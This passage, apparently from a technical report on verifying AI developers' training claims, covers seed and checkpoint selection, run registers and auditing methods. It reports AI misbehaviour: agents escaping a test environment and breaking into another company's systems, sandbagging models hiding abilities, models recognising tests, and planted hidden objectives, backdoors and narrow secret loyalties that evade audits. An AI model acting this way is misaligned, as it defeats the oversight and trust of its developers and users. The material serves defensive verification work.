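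Checkpoints of one run resemble one another, so choosing among them gives a smaller advantage. If the scores of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best of 100 checkpoints leads by 0.32 × 2.51 ≈ 0.79 standard deviations, which is a smaller lead than the best of three separate runs would have.

That formula assumes that scores don't drift during training, but some do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The bad behaviour appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. A developer may therefore have a good safety reason to release an earlier checkpoint.

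### How much safety varies between seeds

Selecting among runs matters only if their results vary, and several experiments have found that they vary a lot. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each setting, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

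The pre-training seed also affects how a model behaves. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with a billion weights each, built from 25 datasets with three pre-training seeds and two post-training seeds. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests worded to get around its safety training. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pre-training run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are very uncertain. Which requests succeeded depended mostly on the pre-training run. Across the requests, the success rates of two models from the same run had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data.

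Reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model generates its own training data. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, rewarded models for dangerous advice in a marked context and tested several ways to keep the behaviour from spreading beyond it. In their simpler experiment, only one method worked with every seed, so a developer that reported only its best seed could have presented some unreliable methods as successes. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure of how far behaviour depended on reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three seeds with the same reward. The measure varied more between seeds than between the two rewards under study.

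The variation between seeds can be small. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its tests of political preferences with three seeds, and the typical standard deviation of its agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method.

A developer can also get a favorable result by chance without retraining. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put the same harmful requests to the same models repeatedly. At a common setting for how randomly a model picks its words, responses switched between refusal and compliance for 19.4% of requests on average. Even at the least random setting, they switched for 7.8%.

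### Evidence that developers select

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best score. To see how much luck could affect a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

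LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two scores had overlapping margins of error and that the paper's simulation of larger gains assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. By LMArena's own analysis, the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.

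These positions are closer than they look, because the gain from luck depends on the noise in each score, and more votes reduce that noise. The best of 50 equally good models will score, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above their mean, so a gain of 11 points implies noise of about 5 points per score. The identical copies had margins of roughly ±21 points, which implies noise of about 11 points if those are 95% intervals, and the best of 50 such copies would gain about 24 points. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this bias, but they can't remove the advantage of tailoring a model to the voters. Willison (2025) quotes an Arena statement that the Llama 4 variant Meta tested was customised for human preference. Arena then had to add the publicly available version separately.

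Arena's rules, as updated in April 2026, still allow developers to test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks a pre-release score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

Spending figures show how much unreported work there could be. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, among other things. Most of this is ordinary research, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it produced candidates for release.

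### Four claims that sound alike

| Claim | What the verifier needs | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "This checkpoint came from this run" | A committed record | Second |
| "We did not choose this seed" | A record, and randomness from outside the developer | Second |
| "This was the only run" | A record, and coverage of other computers | Third |
| "We did not choose this model for its test score" | The developer's reasons | Not checkable |

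Liu and Sharma's certificates support the claim in the top row. The verifier recomputes the fingerprint of the released weights and looks for it in the certificate, then checks a hash of the full checkpoint and a random sample of individual weights. This would expose a developer that released a different model from the one it had tested.

The claim in the bottom row can be replaced with one that a verifier can check. If the verifier kept the test secret until the developer had committed to a model, the developer can't have chosen the model for its score, so the reasons for the choice no longer matter, at least for that test.

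### Seeds that nobody chose

A committed seed shows that the developer didn't change it during the run, but not how many seeds the developer tried beforehand. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for example, the developer commits to the training seed in its specification, and the auditor's randomness only determines which steps to check.

To rule out a chosen seed, part of it has to come from elsewhere after the developer has fixed everything else. The developer publishes a commitment to its settings and data and names a future reading of a public beacon. A beacon is a source of random numbers that nobody can predict before a stated time and anyone can check afterwards. The seed is then

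seed = H( settings ‖ root(data) ‖ beacon value )

Practice runs can still help the developer choose good settings, but they can't reveal which seed it will get. If the verifier supplies the random number instead, the developer has to trust the verifier not to pick a harmful one. (The next section covers backdoors that someone plants through chosen randomness.)

A developer could get around this by making 20 trivial changes to its settings and publishing a commitment for each, which would give it 20 seeds to choose from. The verifier therefore has to count all the commitments, including those the developer abandoned.

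The developer could also run the same seed more than once. Chang and colleagues retrained one model twice with its original seed, starting weights and data order. The three models agreed with each other only slightly more than models from different seeds did, with a correlation of 0.844 compared with about 0.814. Even the two retrained models, which shared the same hardware and software, had a correlation of only 0.851. Tiny, unpredictable differences in how GPUs carry out the same calculation were enough to make the models differ almost as much as if their seeds had been different.

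Exactly reproducible arithmetic would prevent this, but no one has shown that it works across a large cluster. As a partial remedy, the developer can be required to publish a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it exists. A developer running two copies side by side must then commit to one before it knows how either will end. It could still try several continuations between published checkpoints, so the publication deadlines must leave little time for that.

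### What counts as one run

Large training runs rarely go from start to finish without interruption. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model describes about 20 sudden jumps in the loss. The team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

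A run with restarts is a tree, and the released model is at the end of one branch. Going back to an earlier checkpoint because a safety score looked bad counts as another try, but resuming automatically after a hardware fault does not, because the developer makes no choice.

Branching can also be a cheap way to select. Suppose a developer splits a run into 12 stages, trains each stage twice with different random choices, and continues from the better result. Assume that each stage contributes equally and independently to the final variation in scores, and that the developer can see each contribution clearly. Choosing the better of two gains 0.56 standard deviations of one stage, so the total gain is

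12 × 0.56 / √12 ≈ 1.95

standard deviations of the final score. That is about what the best of 25 complete runs would give, but it takes only the compute of two. Real mid-run scores are noisier, so a developer would gain less. It could still truthfully say that it completed only one run.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines the final training run as the one that produced the released version, which excludes the experimental runs that prepared for it. This definition makes sense for estimating costs, but a claim about selection should cover every branch that could have become the released model.

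A developer could fine-tune the same pre-trained model 100 times and choose the safest-looking result, and clause 6 would still be true if a "full" run means one that uses at least a tenth of the released model's compute, as suggested earlier. Experiments by Fraser and colleagues suggest that this selection alone could noticeably change the test result.

### Registers of runs

With a register, the developer records each run before it starts. An entry could contain a commitment to the settings and data, the planned compute, the source of the seed, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The developer later adds the outcome, even for abandoned runs.

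Liu and Sharma's protocol contains a small version of this. The verifier issues a single-use number for each attempt, and an attempt that the developer aborts counts as a rejection. This is meant to stop a dishonest developer from repeating a run until the random checks happen to miss its false steps. A register would extend the rule to runs abandoned because of a test score, though it would need an exception for genuine breakdowns.

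A register should also let honest developers explain deviations. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking, discloses that one experimental condition ran past its planned number of seeds. The paper uses ten seeds for every condition, regardless of the extra runs' results.

Medicine uses registers to address the same problem. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, so that they can't quietly drop failed trials or switch to whichever outcome looks best. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute, whose researchers began registering their trials in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published afterwards. Other changes may have contributed to the fall.

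Many trials have not complied with the rules. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had been properly registered. Of the properly registered trials, 31% showed discrepancies between the registered and published main outcomes. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) looked at 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to report results under US law. Only 41% had results on the register by the deadline, and 64% had results there at any time.

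A register of training runs could improve on a trial register in one respect, because a program can automatically compare a released model with its entry. But hidden runs are a bigger problem than hidden trials, because a training run needs only computers and a small team. A trial involves patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee, any of whom may notice if it disappears. The verifier of training runs therefore still needs coverage to know that the register is complete.

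### Checkpoint rules and held-back tests

A rule fixed in advance limits how freely the developer can select among a run's checkpoints. The developer might commit to releasing the last checkpoint, or the one with the lowest loss on a specified set of texts. The verifier can then apply the rule to the record. The main drawback is that a strict rule could force the developer to release a checkpoint that turned out to be less safe. A better rule would let the developer depart from it after publishing the reason and the scores of both checkpoints.

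The verifier can also hold back a test until the developer has committed to one model. In the example with 20 unsafe models, the chance that at least one passes the developer's own test is 64%. If the developer commits to a model that passed, and the verifier's test is independent with the same 5% error rate, the overall chance that an unsafe model passes both tests is about 3%.

This protection weakens with repeated use. If the verifier lets the developer submit a new model after each failure, 20 submissions bring the chance back to 64%, even if the developer never sees a question. The developer may also write its own test in a similar style and use it to select a model. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 models on the developer's test will score about 1.25 standard deviations above the group's average on the verifier's test.

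### Correcting for the number of tries

A verifier who knows the number of tries, or an upper limit on it, can make the test stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tries. Over 20 tries, the overall chance of a lucky pass stays at or below 5% if each unsafe model has at most a 0.25% chance of passing.

This can take little effort. Suppose each question independently has a 10% chance of exposing an unsafe model, and the model passes only if no question exposes it. Its chance of passing m questions is then 0.9ᵐ.

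| Tries the verifier allows for | Highest acceptable chance per try | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 57 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 94 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 138 |

Under these assumptions, a verifier can account for lucky passes without knowing which runs took place or exactly how many, because a generous estimate of the number adds only a few dozen questions.

The independence assumption fails if an unsafe model recognises the test, because it may then behave well on all 138 questions. If one seed in 1,000 produces such a model, a developer that tries 1,000 seeds has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Adding more questions of the same kind won't expose it, so the verifier needs different kinds of test or a real limit on the number of tries.

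### Grading clause 6

"The released model came from our only full training run" is in the third grade, because only coverage can rule out another run.

The coverage doesn't have to be perfect. If Larch-1 took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP and "full" means more than a tenth of that, the verifier must rule out any hidden run above 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. A verifier who can show that hidden work totals at most 3×10²⁴ FLOP, as in the earlier compute example, can confirm the clause. That much hidden compute could still cover more than 100,000 fine-tuning jobs of 10 million tokens each.

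A developer could make a more useful claim that needs only the second grade: "The released model came from the only run we registered, its seed came from a public beacon, and we applied the registered rule for choosing a checkpoint." The developer could still run private experiments, but would have much less scope to use them to pick a lucky model. To cover fine-tuning too, the developer would have to register that stage in the same way.

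## Safety claims that no record, audit or proof can confirm

The first six clauses of the invented model card describe what the developer did, but clause 7, "training made the model honest", describes the result. With a perfect record of Larch-1's training, a verifier could replay every step and know exactly how the weights came about, but still not know whether the model is honest, because the record lists what went into training and not what the model learned from it. Reuel and colleagues treat verifying a model's properties as a separate open problem from verifying its training data.

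A developer may also claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, that nobody knew of a danger, that the people behind the data gave their consent, or that a model would be unsafe without a certain dataset. Some of these claims cannot be confirmed, but others only seem impossible to confirm.

### Whether a model is honest

One argument that some safety claims cannot be verified relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If honesty is a property of behaviour, it might seem to follow that no procedure can check a model for honesty.

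But the theorem concerns programs that accept inputs of any length and may run forever. A fixed network that reads at most 1,000 tokens and writes at most 1,000 amounts to a very long but finite table of inputs and answers. In principle, someone could go through the whole table. (An AI agent with unlimited external memory is closer to the programs in the theorem.)

The real obstacle is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had been a computer testing a billion billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 10¹¹⁵ inputs by now.

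The verifier therefore has to test a sample, and the rule of thumb for replay applies again. A verifier who sees no lie in n independent random tests can be 95% confident that the model lies on fewer than about 3/n of inputs. The last column of the table applies that limit to a model with 100 million conversations a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
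|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If some kinds of conversation are up to w times as common in use as in the tests, the limit rises to 3w/n. If the tests never include a certain kind of conversation, they put no limit on how often the model lies in conversations of that kind. A model that behaves well whenever an input resembles a test could pass all 300 million tests.

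The verifier also needs a way to recognise a lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The detectors improved when given one layer of the model's internal values as well as its answers, but further layers added little. More access didn't always help with kinds of lie that were missing from the detectors' training data. If a detector catches only a share q of the lies, the limit rises to 3/(qn).

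### Backdoors that inspection can't reveal

Random tests are especially weak against a backdoor, which is designed to have no effect on ordinary inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. The model would still look normal and accurate in the bank's tests.

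Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about such backdoors, both under standard cryptographic assumptions:

- A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This assumes that the verifier can only submit inputs and read outputs.
- For two simple designs, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the verifier has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The designs are a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

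*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extends the second result to networks with many layers. The backdoor is a secret pattern that the trainer can add to any input while barely changing the model's output. Nobody else can feasibly find two inputs that are so different but produce such similar outputs. The backdoored and honest models are also so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart.

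The total variation distance d measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If half of all models have the backdoor, the best possible test is right with probability (1 + d)/2. When the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the theorem limits d to roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If n is 100 million and m is 10,000, d is at most about 0.01, and the best test is right at most about 50.5% of the time. The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. There the limit on d is about 0.57, so a test could be right up to 79% of the time.

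The theorem holds only for networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of random numbers that training never changes.
- The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Text satisfies the last condition, but ordinary language models fail the first because they train their first layer. The middle condition excludes even a typical image classifier with ten categories, because its later layers have to compress. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a current language model. Bogdanov and colleagues cite work from 2024 that covers some language models, but only if the versions without a backdoor also contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

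For networks that meet the conditions, no inspection of the finished model can show that it is clean, but a training record can help. Backdoored training differs from honest training only in how the trainer draws the first layer's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to prevent this: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. A seed from a public beacon would also work. If the trainer instead alters the weights after training, as their first theorem allows, no declared training step leads to the altered weights, and replay can expose the change. The claim "nobody planted a backdoor through the initial random numbers" is therefore in the second grade.

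*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the bad responses attached to inputs that contain the trigger. Training can install such a backdoor only by learning the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

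Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The main limitation is that the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a verifier with no suspicions doesn't have. Kaneko points out that the theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor, not detecting that one exists.

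### How well auditors find planted behaviour

Researchers test auditors by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models by exploiting the biases those reward models supposedly had. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), a later study of the same model, Marks and colleagues gave the model 52 false beliefs about these biases, such as that recipes with chocolate score higher. They then trained it to hide what it was doing.

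Four teams that didn't know the model's objective investigated it, and three of them found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that auditors with access to the training data and weights succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed, so that access seems to have made the difference. This is good evidence that a determined search can work, but it comes from four teams and one model, and that model did have an objective to find.

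*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test, in which an AI auditor examined 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess it. The auditor could make ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool. On the hardest models to audit, its success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

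Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this sort. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds such behaviours 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it finds them 22.2% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8%. *AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. Any false alarms would leave the chance after a clean result higher than these figures.

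*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and another team had to identify which were which. Without being allowed to train the models, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that did not sandbag, partly because the first team had given those three odd but harmless habits. With training allowed, the auditors classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

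Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. After training on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. To check a claim such as "the model can't do this task", a verifier could therefore train the model briefly and test it again, without determining whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models, which performed well when given a password, may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms for other reasons.

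Hidden behaviour is harder to find when it appears only in narrow circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. Five standard questioning techniques never exposed the behaviour when the auditor didn't know the politician's name. When the auditor knew the name, they exposed it in 17% of attempts at best.

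An auditor could try every plausible name and situation. With 1,000 names, 100 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take two million conversations, and the auditor would still have to include the right name and situation among those tested.

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning 100 random transcripts were from each of several training sets. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven transcripts with the highest concern rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three transcripts with the highest rating was poisoned. Either result would be enough to start an investigation.

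But these shares are far higher than an attacker needs. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including at least one. The language model gave its highest rating to about 2% of the harmless transcripts. At that rate, it would flag about 20 million harmless documents if it rated all billion.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend auditing the data and the model, and securing the computers used for training. They expect a systematic political bias to be fairly easy to detect, and a model that schemes on someone's behalf without needing a trigger to be much harder. They accept that certainty may never be possible, so they also recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions.

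### "We did not intend it" and "we did not know"

Suppose two developers leave the same texts out of training, one for safety and the other to save money, and their training records are identical. Any check based only on these records must give the same answer about both developers' motives, so it will be wrong about one of them. More detailed logs of the computation wouldn't help, because the developers' motives don't change the computation.

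Courts nevertheless decide questions of intent and knowledge using emails, meeting notes and testimony, and they accept some risk of error. A verifier can do the same. If a developer says it didn't know its model could help with a cyberattack, an access log showing that its safety team opened the relevant test results a month earlier would refute the claim. No log could confirm the claim, since someone may have mentioned the danger in conversation. Commitments help a little by showing that nobody wrote or edited a document after the fact, but they can't show that its author was sincere.

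Verifiers usually lack a court's powers to demand documents, question witnesses under oath and punish lies. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation with these limits is poor evidence of what a company knew.

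The developer can often replace a claim about its state of mind with one about its actions. For example, it could say "we ran these four tests before release, and these were the results" instead of "we did not know of any danger". A verifier can check the claim about tests against a committed record. This doesn't establish that the developer is innocent, but it does show whether the developer looked for the danger.

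### Whether consent was real and labels were honest

A valid proof of training can rest on false inputs, as in the Halden folder example. If a contractor ticked "consent given" for everyone, a proof that the developer used only records with that mark will still pass. A proof that training used a particular set of labels will also pass, even if the rater who supplied them never read the answers.

Digital signatures make consent easier to verify, as they do raters' choices, if someone reliable has checked who owns the keys. But a signature doesn't show that the person understood the form or felt free to refuse.

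The verifier can still check these facts through ordinary investigation. It could contact a random 300 of the people listed and ask whether they agreed. If all 300 say yes, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those on the list would say no. This assumes that everyone answers truthfully and that those who can't be reached are no different from the rest. To check labels, the verifier can have independent experts relabel a sample, as with human raters. Verifying either kind of claim requires outside evidence as well as a committed record.

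### "Never, anywhere"

The claim "We have never trained any model on these medical records" covers training of any size, at any time, by any employee or contractor, on any computer. No amount of searching can confirm a claim that broad, although a single counterexample would refute it.

Monitoring other computers helps only above a certain scale of training, and fine-tuning jobs can fall far below it. Better monitoring would lower that threshold, but someone can train a small model on a laptop, and no realistic system will track every laptop.

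The developer has to limit the claim to make it checkable. "No run above 3×10²⁴ FLOP on our computers this year used these records" belongs in the third grade. Checking "The released model did not train on these records" requires only a committed record, though the difficulties with paraphrases and false entries described earlier still apply. Most people who ask for the unlimited promise probably need only one of these limited claims.

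### "Without this data it would be unsafe"

A developer can check a claim about how certain data affected a model's safety by training a second model without that data and giving both models the same safety test. Banaei and colleagues used this approach to measure the effect of individual documents, comparing two versions of the end of a training run.

Safety scores also vary with the random seed, so one comparison isn't enough. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, and the developer says the data raised the score by 5. The verifier would need about seven runs with the data and seven without it for an 80% chance of confirming a difference. At $100 million per run, that would cost $1.4 billion. The same experiment might cost very little for data from a short fine-tuning stage. A developer could also use smaller models, but the verifier would then have to assume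 that the effect is similar in the large one.

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a way to predict how a model would have behaved without certain training examples, with no need to retrain it for each question. The method treats the model's behaviour as a mathematical function of the weight training gives to each example. During training, the developer computes summaries of how this function changes when the weights on many examples change together. Someone can later choose a set of examples and a measurement, such as the model's loss on one text, and use the summaries to estimate what the measurement would have been without those examples.

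The method relies on an assumption that Gunn calls stability, which roughly means that small changes to the data have limited effects on the measurement. He proved that, given stability, the prediction error can be made as small as desired. The preparation work grows with 1/ε², where ε sets the size of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as much work.

Gunn tested it on microgpt, a tiny model that learns to write names. He predicted how well the model would handle "max" if training had left out all 18 names containing the letter x. The experiment used 500 summaries, and each takes at least as much computation as a full training run. The formulas in the proof require about 60,000 summaries for an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

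Retraining therefore takes much less compute for a single question. Gunn's method would make sense if thousands of artists each wanted to know whether their work had influenced the same model, since the developer would prepare the summaries only once. It is less suited to checking whether training on a whole topic made the model safer, because the error can grow with the number of deleted examples. Nobody has shown that stability holds for a large language model.

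A counterfactual claim therefore belongs in the second grade if it names the data, the training procedure and the test, though "unsafe" still means only a low score on that test. The developer has to commit to all three, and the verifier can replay samples of both sets of runs.

### What interpretability and formal verification now deliver

The best objection to calling honesty uncheckable is that nobody has proved that it can't be checked. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, but mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinitely many numbers without trying each one. Someone who understood how a network works might be able to prove that it never lies, or find the part that makes it lie.

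Formal verification, which proves statements about a network's behaviour for every input in a given range, already works on a small scale. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved safety properties of networks with 300 hidden units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so all known methods can take exponentially longer as networks grow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that pick the largest number from a short list. Understanding a network better led to shorter proofs, which is encouraging. But these proofs rely on an exact definition of picking the largest number, and nobody has written a comparable definition of honesty.

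Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, can already find some planted behaviour. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities a model gives each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. On the model from the game run by Marks and colleagues, words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language) stood out, and both correspond to biases the model had learned to hide. The comparison needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which a developer with a complete training record could supply.

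*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promotion of an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They found internal features that corresponded to the objectives, and suppressing those features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. But they found the features by comparing prompts that brought out the behaviour with prompts that didn't, so they already knew which behaviour to look for.

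Results are weaker when the auditor doesn't know what it is looking for. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or changed a model's internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the auditor slightly worse on average on models with stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that short, narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces, so behaviour that developed gradually during training might be harder to find.

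These methods are better at finding a problem than at showing that there is none. To conclude that a model has no hidden objective, the verifier has to know how often the method would miss one. Experiments with planted objectives can measure that rate only for objectives of the same kind as the planted ones.

Future progress could still make honesty or the absence of hidden behaviour checkable from the weights. It wouldn't do the same for claims about motive, consent or work on unknown computers, because the weights don't contain the necessary information.

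### Grading clause 7

"Training made the model honest" combines a claim about Larch-1's behaviour with a claim about what caused it.

A verifier can use the finished model to check a limited version of the behavioural claim, such as "detector J found no lies in 3,000 random conversations from this source". The verifier should keep the conversations secret until the developer has committed to the model. If J flags none of them, the verifier can be 95% confident that J would flag fewer than 0.1% of conversations from that source. The true rate of lying could be higher, depending on how many lies J misses.

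Checking the causal claim requires a committed record. The verifier can run the same test on the finished model and on a checkpoint from just before the relevant training stage. To attribute any improvement to one dataset or reward, the developer would have to repeat that stage without it, using several seeds.

The clause's plain meaning is that Larch-1 is honest in every situation, including ones nobody has thought to test. No current method can confirm this, so the clause belongs in the fourth grade. Unlike a claim about motive, it could move up if researchers found an exact definition of honesty and a way to prove that a large network satisfies it.

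## What to ask for before, during and after training

A verifier who arrives after a training run can still ask for almost any file, but the developer can no longer prove that the file existed before anyone knew what the verifier would check. A hash published today shows only that the file exists today, and the developer may have had a year to write a false record of the data it used. Verifiers should therefore first ask for the items that nobody can supply later.

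Most of those items cost little to store. In a run of 100,000 steps, a 32-byte hash for each step takes 3.2 megabytes in total. Saving the weights of a 405-billion-weight model every 1,000 steps of that run takes about 81 terabytes. Replay also needs the optimizer's state, and saving both takes several times as much storage. If the developer keeps those checkpoints, the two sides can negotiate later how many steps to replay.

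### Before the first step

| What to ask for | Claim that nobody can fully confirm later without it |
|---|---|
| Written definitions of training compute, a "full" run and each filter | "We stayed within the limit", because the developer could pick the definition that fits the result |
| Hashes of the training code and of the data, both before and after filtering | "No document in the run triggers filter F" |
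| Hashes of the reward code, reward models, and judges' prompts and settings | "We used this reward from the start" |
| A seed that depends on a future beacon reading | "We did not choose this seed" |
| A register entry for the run, with a rule for choosing the checkpoint | "We released the checkpoint that our rule picked" |
| A list of computing sites, with meters and network taps already working | "There was no other full run" |

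Some rows have substitutes that can still be requested late. A cloud company may hold a dated backup of the dataset, and old electricity bills give a rough idea of how heavily a data centre was used. Both are weaker than a commitment, and the bills can't show what the chips were doing. A treaty partner should begin with the bottom row, because a rival government may have a strong motive to hide a run, but a publisher asking about its own archive can skip that row.

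The verifier should make commitments too. It can publish a hash of its held-back tests and of the secret seed that selects which steps to check. This assures the developer that the verifier didn't rewrite a test after seeing the model, and the public that it didn't quietly drop a test the model failed. Publishers who want to detect unlicensed use have to insert random numbers into their text before putting it online.

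### While the run is going

The developer sends the verifier a hash of each checkpoint within hours of saving it, along with signed logs of the data order and of everything each scorer received. Without the scorers' inputs, the verifier can't later rule out that a scorer read the model's reasoning. Some of these inputs, such as web search results, disappear quickly.

The developer also has to report restarts and changes. Unexpected interruptions stopped Meta's Llama 3 training nearly eight times a day, so a program can report automatic restarts. The developer should explain in writing only when a person chose to go back to an earlier checkpoint, drop data or change a setting, and should list the test scores that person had seen. Without these reports, the verifier can't confirm that the developer didn't run several branches and choose among them. Replaying the training won't reveal this,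 because the branch the developer kept will replay perfectly.

Each change to the reward needs a new hash before training uses it. A verifier who also reads 100 scorer inputs every week should soon catch any error as widespread as the one that affected Mythos Preview.

The verifier also has to issue random challenges before the developer deletes most copies of the weights. After that, the verifier can still replay the training between two saved checkpoints, but less exactly.

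### After the run

The developer first publishes the hash of the one model it intends to release. The verifier then reveals its secret seed, which selects documents, steps and episodes. The developer opens those parts of the record and the verifier replays them. The verifier also has to wait for the final model's hash before using the held-back tests. If the developer sees the questions earlier, the verifier has to write another test.

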